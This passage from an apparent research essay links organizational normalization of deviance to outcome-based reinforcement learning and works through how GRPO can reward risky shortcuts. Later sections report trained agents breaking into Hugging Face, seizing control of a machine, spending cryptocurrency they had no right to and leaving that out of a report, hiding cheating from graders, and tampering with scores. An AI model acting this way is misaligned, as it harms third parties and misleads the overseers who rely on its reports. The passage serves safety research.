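If people learn from what they recognize as failure, organizations that have failed should improve more than those that have only succeeded. Madsen and Desai tested this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) using orbital launches, where failures are hard to miss or hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later.

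They also estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held, after three years organizations would keep about 70 percent of what they had learned from failures and 4 percent of what they had learned from successes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the researchers say they found little significant learning from success, though they allow that it may happen in other settings. As an example, Desai contrasts NASA's mild response to the foam strike on Atlantis with its huge investigation after the loss of Columbia.

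The statistical method behind these numbers has a serious problem. Researchers in this field often predict each result from an organization's total number of earlier successes and its total number of earlier failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among those that use this method, along with a 2002 study of airline accidents. The paper also tested the method on random data in which nobody could learn anything, and the results still showed learning from failure far more often than chance should allow.

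One cause is that each stretch between failures ends in a failure, when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. Suppose an organization with a constant risk succeeds three times and fails, then succeeds four times and fails again. The regression compares results within stretches that have the same number of earlier failures, so its estimates link accumulated successes to a higher chance of failure and, to balance this, link past failures to a higher chance of success, even though the organization hasn't changed. The other cause is that running totals violate the assumptions of the usual significance tests, so chance patterns appear statistically significant.

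The same researchers then studied 111,719 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011. Using the common technique, they again found strong evidence of learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the transplant records. They also used a safer method, which considered only whether the previous patient at the same center had died within a day of surgery. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of just over 1 percent. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that surgeons did better right after a failure.

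Launch organizations may still have learned from failure. The launch study used extra controls that may have reduced the problem, and the engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines clearly did learn from early failures. But the false result points in the same direction as the reported one, so we can't tell from the launch numbers how much organizations learn from failure. A 2013 study of heart surgeons by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it used the common technique and found nearly the opposite. Individual surgeons improved with their own successes and did worse after their own failures.

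The best field evidence on near misses comes from airlines. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. This study may have statistical problems too, since it also relates safety to past experience. Still, it isn't clear why such problems would make airlines appear to learn from only the obviously dangerous near misses, and the difference fits the results of the experiments with resilient and vulnerable near misses.

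Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that a danger was obvious only when the event fit a category the industry recognized and people knew that such events had caused accidents before. Airlines can therefore take an old danger seriously without needing a new crash each time. But this kind of learning helps less with a danger that has not yet killed anyone. NASA, for example, had not lost a shuttle to a leaking O-ring before January 1986 or to foam before February 2003.

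Even with good data, it can be difficult to tell what a near miss means. The same release describes a month of surveillance at four US airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. It happened 8 times in 148,883 encounters between aircraft at John F. Kennedy in New York, and 21 times in 253,360 at Atlanta. Minneapolis–St. Paul had 6 cases in 64,607 and Memphis had 5 in 16,433. Per 100,000 encounters, that is about 5 at Kennedy, 8 at Atlanta, 9 at Minneapolis and 30 at Memphis. (The release says Atlanta's rate was 31 percent higher than Minneapolis's, but its own counts make it about 11 percent lower.)

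Madsen and his colleagues ask whether an airport with more close calls is more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft that are close together. It is impossible to tell which from the number of close calls. A controller who believes the airport is better at handling them will treat every further close call as proof of skill. Close calls interpreted this way are resilient near misses.

### How general the process is

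Safety researchers have found normalization of deviance in many industries besides NASA's. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021, found 147 publications and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that dealt only with the space shuttle. Fourteen of the 33 covered healthcare, nine covered energy and process industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power, and the other ten covered railways, aviation, firefighting, food processing and industry in general.

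The same themes came up across these industries: pressure to produce, leaders who overlook shortcuts, badly designed procedures, and a lack of bad consequences. Anesthesia staff disconnected monitors before patients were fully awake so that the next operation could start. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. In one railway study, using observation, interviews and simulated scenarios with 28 participants, drivers had gradually changed how they read cautionary signals to keep trains moving. On some journeys they routinely drove the whole way under caution, so the signal no longer indicated anything unusual.

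Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. Part of the reason may be that healthcare workers often break a rule for the patient's sake. A nurse who skips a step to spare someone pain, or to reach a sicker patient sooner, may see the danger and think it worth accepting. That can still become a bad habit, but it begins with a judgment about competing harms rather than a string of lucky results.

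The review by Sedlar and colleagues shows that specialists in many industries recognize the pattern and describe it in similar terms, but it doesn't measure how common the pattern is or how much danger it adds. The search terms were "normalization of deviance," "risk normalization" and close variants, so the search found papers by people who already thought the idea applied. The reviewers describe most of this literature as conceptual, and for that reason did not grade the quality of the papers. By their classification, 13 of the 33 papers are conceptual articles. About 14 more rely on case studies, accident and incident reports, or malpractice claims. The evidence is therefore weaker than *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it cites the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined.

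Researchers often choose cases because they ended in an accident, which makes it harder to find out how often people take the same risks safely. Vaughan studied NASA because Challenger had been lost, and most of the well-known examples were also chosen after an accident. Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 ran off a runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. Its pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach, which had worked before. Georgetown University presented the crash in a release as a clear example of normalization of deviance, but didn't report how many other crews had flown such approaches and landed safely.

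Even if drift preceded every accident, that would prove little without knowing how common drift is among organizations that had no accident. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 hospitals have relaxed a safety rule, and 1 in 100 hospitals has a serious accident whether or not it relaxed the rule. There will be nine accidents at the hospitals that relaxed the rule and one at the rest. Investigators will find a relaxed rule in nine of the ten cases and may well blame it, although relaxing it made no difference.

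Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure." Organizations that have not had a disaster seldom give outsiders the same access to their records.

Drift that does no harm is also hard for the people involved to notice. Patient Safety Solutions' *Great Article on Normalization of Deviance in the OR* (2025) summarizes a review of surgical settings by Bryan Wilbanks and a colleague, who found that identifying drift often takes an observer who watches clinicians at work and deliberately looks for it. The clinicians may not think they are doing anything wrong, even when someone points it out. A count based on staff reports would therefore miss many of the harmless cases, which are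 needed to work out how often drift ends badly.

The objection does not apply to the experiments, in which researchers assigned people to read about a near miss or not and then compared their choices. It also does not mean that drift is harmless, since engineers can trace in physical detail how the O-rings and the foam destroyed two shuttles. But how often drift leads to disaster is unknown. NASA flew with accepted anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, and two of them led to the loss of a crew in 113 flights. Nobody has a comparable count of the standards that other organizations relaxed and what happened afterwards.

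## Why training on outcomes would reward shortcuts that did not fail

An AI agent in training makes far more attempts than NASA made shuttle flights, and a program grades every one of them. A record that long should make risky habits easier to notice. But a grader records only what its designers built it to check, and a risky habit can earn a better score than the careful way of working. The argument that outcome-based training would teach agents to take shortcuts has four premises:

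1. Training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely, whatever those steps were.
2. Some steps that skip a safeguard or leave the permitted scope of a task raise the chance of passing. These are the shortcuts.
3. The disasters that shortcuts can cause are rare in training, or the grader doesn't see them, or it scores them no worse than an ordinary failure.
4. The agent keeps the habit in places where a failure would do serious harm.

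Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty database within a time limit. It can back up the data first, which is slow, or start the repair at once. Skipping the backup leaves more time for the repair, so the agent finishes more often. But in rare cases the repair wipes the data, and without a backup the agent can't restore it.

### How a reward becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks its next step in each situation. A basic rule for doing this is the policy gradient, which makes the steps of an attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. In symbols, the change to the model's adjustable numbers, θ, is proportional to

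average over attempts of [(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here R is the reward for the attempt and b is the baseline. The agent's step at time t is aₜ, and hₜ is everything it had read and done before that step. π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of that step under the policy. ∇ is the change in θ that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, and Σₜ sums these changes over all steps.

The rule comes from trying to raise the average reward, which is the sum of each possible attempt's probability times its reward. An attempt's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's steps and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms then drop out, because changing θ doesn't change how a database responds to a given command. The training program can therefore improve the agent without any information about why an attempt passed.

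The rule multiplies the whole sum by a single reward, so every step gets the same credit. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, complaining that training therefore reinforces even the mistaken steps in a successful attempt.

Over many attempts, the wrong turns tend to cancel out. But a shortcut helps the agent pass, so it appears in successes more often than in failures, and more training strengthens it.

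Developers have a good reason to reward outcomes without judging the steps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts objectives that judge outcomes with objectives that judge actions, such as training a system to imitate what people do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't specify the right steps, but can still reward an agent for finding a cure. Because this reward leaves the method to the agent, it allows shortcuts as well as better methods.

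### A shortcut that pays

Suppose the agent passes 80 percent of its attempts when it makes the backup and 90 percent when it doesn't, and that skipping the backup causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.80 with the backup and 0.90 without it. The disasters are already counted among the failures without the backup, so they don't reduce the difference of 0.10.

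If the agent takes the shortcut in a share s of its attempts, its average reward is 0.80 + 0.10s, which is highest when it always takes the shortcut. In the simplest policy, a single adjustable number sets the odds of taking the shortcut, and the average update to that number is proportional to 0.10 × s × (1 − s). This update is about 25 times larger when the agent takes the shortcut half the time than when it takes it once in a hundred attempts. An agent that never skips the backup therefore can't learn to skip it, while one that skips it occasionally learns to do so more often, slowly at first and then faster.

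The designers could give a disaster a lower reward than an ordinary failure. If a disaster earns −D instead of 0, the shortcut's average reward is 0.90 − D/1,000, which falls to 0.80 when D is 100. Even a penalty 50 times the reward for a pass would leave the shortcut ahead by 0.05.

Even a penalty of 100 has no effect until a disaster happens. The chance that 500 shortcut attempts include no disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. The record would then show about 450 passes, compared with 400 for 500 careful attempts. One disaster would lower the shortcut's average to about 0.70, which is 0.10 below the careful route's. So although this penalty makes the two routes equal in the long run, most stretches of 500 attempts still favor the shortcut. Doubling the penalty would make the careful route better on average, but the shortcut would still look better in the 61 percent of stretches without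 a disaster.

### One update from a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the policy gradient, compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced it. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. *SkillForge* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that act over many steps, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole attempt.

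Suppose four of eight attempts skip the backup and all four pass, while two of the four careful attempts pass. The average reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each failure has an advantage of −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. For any group of N attempts with k passes, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simplifies the advantage to √((N − k)/k) for a pass and −√(k/(N − k)) for a failure.

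All four shortcut attempts get +0.58. Two of the four careful attempts also get +0.58, but the other two get −1.73, so the careful attempts average −0.58. The update therefore makes skipping the backup more likely.

The shortcut did unusually well in this group. If its true pass rate is 90 percent and the careful route's is 80 percent, the shortcut gets more passes in about 44 percent of groups with four of each. The two tie in about 40 percent. The careful route gets more in about 16 percent, so some updates push the agent back toward making backups. But over many such groups, the shortcut's advantage averages about +0.13 and the careful route's about −0.13.

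In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with pass/fail rewards, each update points from the average failing attempt toward the average passing one. The standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts sets the strength of the update. When all the attempts pass or all fail, it is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. They estimate that this would happen to 44 percent of groups of eight attempts in a collection of about 215,000 math problems.

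In the database example, all eight attempts pass in about 27 percent of evenly split groups. These groups do nothing to discourage the four attempts that skipped the backup, and a developer who tries to train on these groups anyway could reinforce the shortcut further. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial failures to a group in which every attempt passed. With one artificial failure and eight real passes, each real pass gets an advantage of about +0.33, whether or not it skipped the backup.

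### When a larger penalty makes no difference

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of a penalty. Suppose seven attempts pass, each with a reward of 1, and the eighth ends in a disaster with a reward of −D. The average reward is (7 − D)/8, so the disaster's reward is 7(D + 1)/8 below average. The standard deviation is √7 × (D + 1)/8. When the training program divides the disaster's distance below average by the standard deviation, D + 1 cancels out, so the disaster's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, however large the penalty is.

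The result is the same whether D is 0, as in an ordinary failure, 100, or a million. If a group of eight has just one failure, training penalizes the agent no more for wiping the database than for running out of time.

When the other seven rewards aren't all equal, the disaster's advantage is slightly above −2.65 and approaches it as the penalty grows. With six passes, one ordinary failure and one disaster with a reward of −100, the disaster gets −2.65, each pass gets +0.38, and the ordinary failure gets +0.35. The ordinary failure gets almost the same advantage as a pass because the disaster's penalty is so large.

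A penalty of 100 was enough to cancel the shortcut's lead with raw rewards, but no penalty is enough with standardized advantages. Disasters affect about one in 250 of the evenly split groups, and even an unlimited penalty would lower the shortcut's average advantage of 0.13 by only about 0.001. Each disaster also makes the other shortcuts in its group look better, because they score far higher than it does.

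The limit is looser in larger groups. For n attempts it is −√(n − 1), which is about −7.9 for the 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath*. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which makes the limit for eight attempts about −2.47.

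Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the same cancellation with a small bonus instead of a large penalty. Wang trained agents on household tasks in a text game and gave them a little extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this bonus, and standardizing scaled those differences up to full size. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing the tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help, but removing the division by the standard deviation brought the agents back to the level of those trained without a bonus. Wang used fairly small models and a reward for prediction, not a penalty for disasters, but the cancellation works the same way for both.

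Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division. Bay and Yearick explain that a variant called Dr. GRPO does this. In a group with seven passes and a penalty of 100, the disaster's advantage would then be about −88. The three shortcuts that passed would get about +13 each, but the total for all four shortcuts would still be strongly negative. The penalty could then discourage shortcuts, provided that a disaster happened during training and the grader noticed it.

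### Rare failures and ungraded failures

Running more attempts helps with only some disasters. The table shows four ways a wiped database could fail to discourage the agent from skipping backups.

| Why the disaster has little effect | Effect on the shortcut's average reward | Result of running more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| It happens once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader penalizes it | Falls by a thousandth of the penalty | Disasters appear, about ten in 10,000 attempts |
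| The grader treats it as an ordinary failure | None beyond the 10 percent that fail | More disasters, each with a reward of 0 |
| The grader doesn't check for it | None | More disasters, with no effect on the reward |
| It can't happen in the training environment | None | No disasters, however many attempts |

In the first row, where failure is rare, a developer needs about 3,000 shortcut attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster. That number is practical for a training program but far too many for a space agency. If the agent takes the shortcut and skips the backup in 1 percent of its attempts, the developer needs about 300,000 attempts in all. By the time disasters appear regularly, the agent may already take the shortcut often.

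A failure that the grader doesn't check for can be common. If the grader only checks that the repaired database answers a test query, it will pass an agent that has deleted ten years of customer records but left the test data intact. This could happen in half of all attempts without lowering the reward, and more training with the same grader would keep rewarding it. Someone has to notice what the grader misses before the developer can change what it checks.

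The safety of training environments creates a similar problem. Developers often run agents on disposable copies of software, so that a mistake does no lasting damage and the next attempt can start afresh. If an agent wipes a database of made-up records, no one is harmed, and the training record would contain no evidence of what happens when the records are real.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested ungraded harm directly. They used GRPO to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the shortest path to the goal crosses a hazardous tile, and crossing it lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. A hidden safety score, not used in training, counted the crossing as harmful even without a supervisor.

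Before training, the models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, with no gap between the two. After training, the reward was higher than the hidden score at every model size. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25, and two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The agents found the short path immediately, and it scored higher than most of the alternatives in each group. A method that assigns credit to individual steps didn't help, because the agents almost never tried the safe path, which left nothing to compare the short path with.

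In another puzzle, a disaster could score better than an ordinary failure. The agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. It lost a point for each step, and entering the water ended the attempt. Smaller models learned to head for the water, because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering without finding the goal. But in a puzzle with lava, where the reward and the safety score were identical, training improved models of every size.

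These results support the claim that outcome-based training can reinforce harm that its reward leaves out. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the hazardous tile lay on the path the agents usually took. Çağatan and Zhao also didn't tell the agents what the task was or which tiles were dangerous, so the puzzles can't show what an agent would do if it understood the risk.

### When the grader notices the shortcut

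Skipping a safeguard often does not help an agent pass, though the argument assumes it does. An agent that runs the tests before handing in a program catches mistakes, just as a programmer does. If skipping the backup lowered the pass rate from 80 to 75 percent, because some repairs need a second try from a clean copy, training would discourage the shortcut even if no disaster occurred. The argument applies only to safeguards that protect something the score leaves out, such as other people's data or the limits of the agent's permission.

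Graders can also check for the shortcut itself. In the database example, the grader could search the agent's log for a backup command and fail any attempt without one. A missing backup is visible in every attempt that skips it, while a wiped database turns up only once in 1,000. Even if the grader caught only one in nine of the shortcuts that would otherwise pass, the shortcut's pass rate would fall from 90 to 80 percent and its lead would disappear.

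The most serious objection to this argument is that a grader can withhold the reward for a shortcut even when it causes no harm. But this works only for shortcuts that the designers thought of and can recognize. If the grader checks only that a backup file exists, an agent that creates an empty one will pass, and training will make that trick more likely.

Developers could have a second model judge each step instead of using a fixed list of forbidden acts. *DeepSeekMath* tested step-by-step scoring of mathematical reasoning. Karpathy told Patel that laboratories were trying to use language models as judges, but that an agent trained against such a judge for long enough would almost certainly find ways to fool it. In one case he described, answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" suddenly began to receive perfect scores because the judge had never seen such nonsense. Developers can correct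 the judge each time, but Karpathy expected every new version to have its own weaknesses.

Some shortcuts are also good ideas. In its 2026 report on agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI describes training attempts in which out-of-scope steps had earned positive reward. It adds that the boundary is hard to draw because hidden efficiencies can be just what a developer wants from an agent. Penalizing every unexpected step would remove much of the benefit of training on outcomes.

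### Whether the agent keeps the habit

A training environment may rightly permit risks that would be unacceptable elsewhere. A company that trains an agent to find security holes has to let it attack something, just as engineers fire a rocket motor on a test stand before anyone rides on it. Skipping a backup of made-up records may not be a violation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks how developers could teach a model not to hack aggressively if it has never learned what aggressive hacking is. He says he knows little about how this training works in practice, but his question is fair. In such cases, the danger depends on whether the agent behaves differently when the stakes are real.

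The policy gradient changes the probability of a step given everything the agent has read so far, so a capable agent might learn to skip backups of test data and still make them for a hospital. It may have learned from its other training that losing patient records is serious. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in a security test could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

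That large difference counts against the idea that a habit from training reappears everywhere. But OpenAI measured it in a single test and changed both the software and the instructions, so the result doesn't show that the models recognized a danger and chose to be careful. Even a low remaining rate can matter. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in half of its training attempts and a hundredth as often, or 0.5% of the time, in ordinary use. It would take 50,000 shortcuts over ten million tasks, and if one in 1,000 of those caused a disaster, there would be about 50 disasters.

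Training also doesn't reward an agent for knowing about a danger unless that knowledge helps it pass. An agent that makes the backup because it understands what could go wrong still passes only 80 percent of the time, so the updates still push it toward the shortcut. If none of the training tasks has real stakes, the agent doesn't learn from the reward to tell test data from real data. It has to learn that some other way, and it may still confuse the two when the developer has made the test environment look realistic.

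Marklund and colleagues argue that greater ability makes the danger worse. They prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to write a change that anyone accepted, let alone one that did serious damage.

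Their proof assumes an agent that finds the best possible way to maximize its reward, which is a much stronger assumption than that training makes some steps more likely than others. The catastrophe in their model also results from the agent's best plan, whereas a wiped database is an accident that the agent usually avoids. Their work still gives a reason to doubt that ability alone will make agents careful. Finding a shortcut that works takes some skill, and a more skilled agent will find more of them.

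### How far the comparison with NASA goes

Both at NASA and in training, a risk that happened to work out counts in favor of taking it again. But NASA engineers had to give reviewers a reason for accepting damage, and Boisjoly could read those reasons and object. Training changes how likely a model is to take a step without producing a reason that anyone could challenge.

Training can change what an agent does without changing its beliefs about risk. After thousands of updates, an agent might therefore skip nearly every backup and still correctly explain why skipping backups is dangerous. Asking it about the risk would then be a poor way to find out whether it makes backups.

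At NASA the standard itself shifted, whereas in training the written rule can stay the same while the agent breaks it more and more often. The baseline shifts instead, because it is the average reward, which measures performance and not safety. When every attempt includes a backup, the average is 0.80, and a typical careful attempt matches it. Once nearly every attempt skips the backup, the average is close to 0.90, and a typical careful attempt falls about 0.10 short. As the shortcut becomes more common, careful attempts score worse relative to the average, even though they work as well as before.

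NASA and GRPO training also respond differently to disaster. After losing Challenger, NASA stopped flying shuttles, investigated the accident and redesigned the joint. In GRPO with groups of eight, a disaster produces one advantage of about −2.65, and training continues with the next group. But a developer can run an agent on a thousand practice databases to measure how often it wipes them, and NASA could never have tested its shuttles that way.

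A training update also has no standard of its own to relax, so a shortcut can become common in training without being normalization of deviance in the strict sense. Normalization begins when people at the developer see that the agent is taking shortcuts their own rules forbid, and accept it because nothing has gone wrong.

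## What has been seen in trained agents

Since 2025, developers and researchers have published enough about trained agents to test the argument about shortcuts. Their reports cover several kinds of misbehavior that are worth distinguishing. An agent cheats for reward when it earns a pass without doing the task its designers intended, for example by copying the answer from a file it has no permission to read. It crosses a boundary when it goes beyond what it is permitted to do, such as by logging in with someone else's password, whether or not this earns a pass. It accepts a risk of disaster when it takes a step that usually does no harm but could do a great deal, like repairing a database without a backup. A single act can fit all of these descriptions. Accepting a risk of disaster is the closest to what NASA did with O-rings and foam, but there is the least evidence for it.

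### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test tasks.

OpenAI later reviewed millions of attempts from training and testing, using the reasoning that its models write out as they work. It found training attempts in which an agent had gone outside the scope of its task and earned a positive reward. In one, the agent had to recreate software without access to the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and passed. In another, the agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a specific time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gave itself full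 control of it and changed the time stamp directly.

Copying the software was cheating for reward, because the task was to work out how the original behaved. What the agent did with the time stamp is harder to call cheating, because the post ended up exactly as the task required, but the agent crossed a boundary to get there. OpenAI says the reward reinforced the copying, and that rewards like the one for the time stamp can reinforce more behavior of that kind.

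OpenAI also measured how such behavior changed over part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. Agents probed the computer systems around them for out-of-bounds routes more and more often. They also cheated more, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a program's code. They sent each other unauthorized messages at a fairly constant rate, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, though OpenAI found little sign that they tried to hide it from people.

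This is direct evidence from OpenAI's own training runs that shortcuts can earn reward. But OpenAI did not report a comparison run in which the same model trained without reward for going out of bounds. Models also become more capable during training, and that alone might lead them to probe their surroundings more often. The examples of rewarded probing make reinforcement a likely cause of at least part of the increase.

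### When the permitted route cannot work

In the database example, the careful route passed 80 percent of the time and the shortcut 90 percent. If the permitted route can't succeed at all, any shortcut that ever works will do better. Developers sometimes create such tasks by accident. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It worked on the task for a long time, then tried and failed to get online through a server that supplied software packages.

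Training can also reinforce a shortcut unusually strongly when a task is impossible. Suppose eight agents attempt such a task, and seven fail honestly while the eighth passes by leaving the permitted scope. Under GRPO, the lone pass has an advantage of √7, or about +2.65. On an easy task that seven of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √(1/7), or about +0.38. The update from the out-of-scope success is therefore seven times as strong as the update from an ordinary success on the easy task. OpenAI has not said that it used this exact rule, but many methods that compare attempts at the same task also tend to favor a rare success.

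The test that led to the break-in also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, though some of these may just have been very hard. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on a shared server. Part of the reason may be that agents spent longer on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the message board.

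Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis of the July test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating, so even a 1 percent chance of cheating successfully would raise its average score. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behavior. The July scores could not have taught the agents to cheat, because a test doesn't update a model the way training does. But the scoring could matter if the agents had trained under similar rules or worked out how the test would grade them.

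The Infosecurity Magazine article *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists much the same conditions for unintended hacking: a very hard or impossible task, agents with a wide range of tools, and a grade that depends only on the final answer and does not count harm to others. These conditions are common in outcome-based training, although most tasks presumably have a permitted solution.

OpenAI describes the break-in as an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. That seems fair for the break-in, but it is less convincing for the training findings, because agents had already learned to probe their surroundings on tasks as ordinary as editing a social media post.

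Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a later case, also from training. In June 2026, an agent needed practice currency to finish a task on a test version of a cryptocurrency network. It couldn't get any through the usual channels, so it searched for accounts that anyone could open with publicly known recovery phrases and spent money from one of them. In its reasoning, it asked whether this was ethical, then wrote that the money was effectively abandoned and had no value. Its final report left out where the money had come from. OpenAI discovered the case three months later and commented that a model can substitute its own judgment of likely harm for the account holder's permission.

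The agent crossed a boundary and wrote down why the violation would do no harm, much as NASA's staff did when they approved a waiver. But its reason concerned the value of the money, not whether earlier thefts had turned out fine, so it differs from the reasoning from past success that Vaughan described.

In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that outside testers had seen agents running on both companies' models take unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

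### Experiments with planted loopholes

Many things change at once in a developer's training run, so it is hard to tell what caused a habit. Researchers can isolate causes better in small experiments where they know every loophole in advance.

One of Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles was a boat race. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps, but rewarded it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it could earn points by stepping back and forth over a single tile. Before training, the models did badly on both the reward and a hidden score for progress around the track. After training, the two largest models earned a reward of about 22, but their hidden score was near 0 out of a maximum of about 50.

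In the supervisor puzzle, the agent cheated for reward by taking a hazardous path that lost it points only if someone was watching. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the agent to consider unexplored areas and to ask whether the obvious move was the best one. The agent explored more at first but settled on the hazardous path once it found that path.

Some larger models behaved similarly without any training on the puzzles. GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13 in the supervisor puzzle. This shows that agents can prefer the short path even on a task that is new to them. It doesn't show what a model would do without reinforcement learning, because GPT-5-mini's developer had already trained it in other ways.

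Some failures were also misunderstandings, because the agents had no description of the task. When the researchers told one large model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. In another puzzle, a model scored well on safety by accepting an interruption, but only because it mistook the tile that switched it off for an object to collect. A hidden score can therefore overstate or understate how reckless an agent is.

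IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a broader set of experiments by a team under Pin-Yu Chen. The researchers built four training games, each with a flaw, and trained several kinds of language models on them:

- In a summarizing game, the reward depended on how many words a summary shared with a reference text, and models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful to readers.
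- In a coding game, models could change the field that held their score, and they learned to do that instead of solving the problem.
- Another game mixed harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and models learned to refuse harmful requests in the style of a safety test but not in the style of an ordinary user.
- In a self-grading game, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right, and when the researchers audited these reports only occasionally, the models learned to claim success every time.

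In the last two games, models found the exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then used it more and more. In the summarizing game, the flawed measure rewarded the exploit from the start.

Of these, the self-grading game most closely resembles the problem of rare disasters, because dishonesty usually earns points and is only occasionally penalized. To use invented numbers, suppose admitting a wrong answer earns 0 points, a false claim of success earns 1, and a false claim that the researchers audit loses 4. A false claim then loses 1.5 points on average if they audit half of all claims, but gains 0.5 if they audit one in ten. The same penalty can therefore discourage a habit or fail to, depending on how often it applies.

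IBM Research doesn't report how often the models cheated, so readers can't judge how strong the effects were. Three of the games are about cheating for reward. The one with harmful requests also involves crossing a boundary, since the models complied with requests they should have refused. But an audit is less serious than a disaster, because it takes away some of the model's reward and nobody else is harmed when a false claim goes undetected in a laboratory game.

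*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which flaws an agent will exploit. It describes 36 main training runs in which other language models graded a small language model's answers. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one known exploit, as a developer might after finding it. Before training, they recorded predictions of which exploit would win, and they were right in three of the four runs. Predictions based only on how often each exploit fooled the grader were wrong in all four.

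The study also measured how inclined the model already was to use each exploit. This matters because training can strengthen a shortcut only after the agent has tried it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites an earlier experiment in which one grader failed many tests for weaknesses, yet the model in training did not exploit it. The model did exploit a more accurate grader derived from the first. So a developer can't tell which shortcuts will spread just by counting a grader's mistakes.

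### Whether cheating spreads to new tasks

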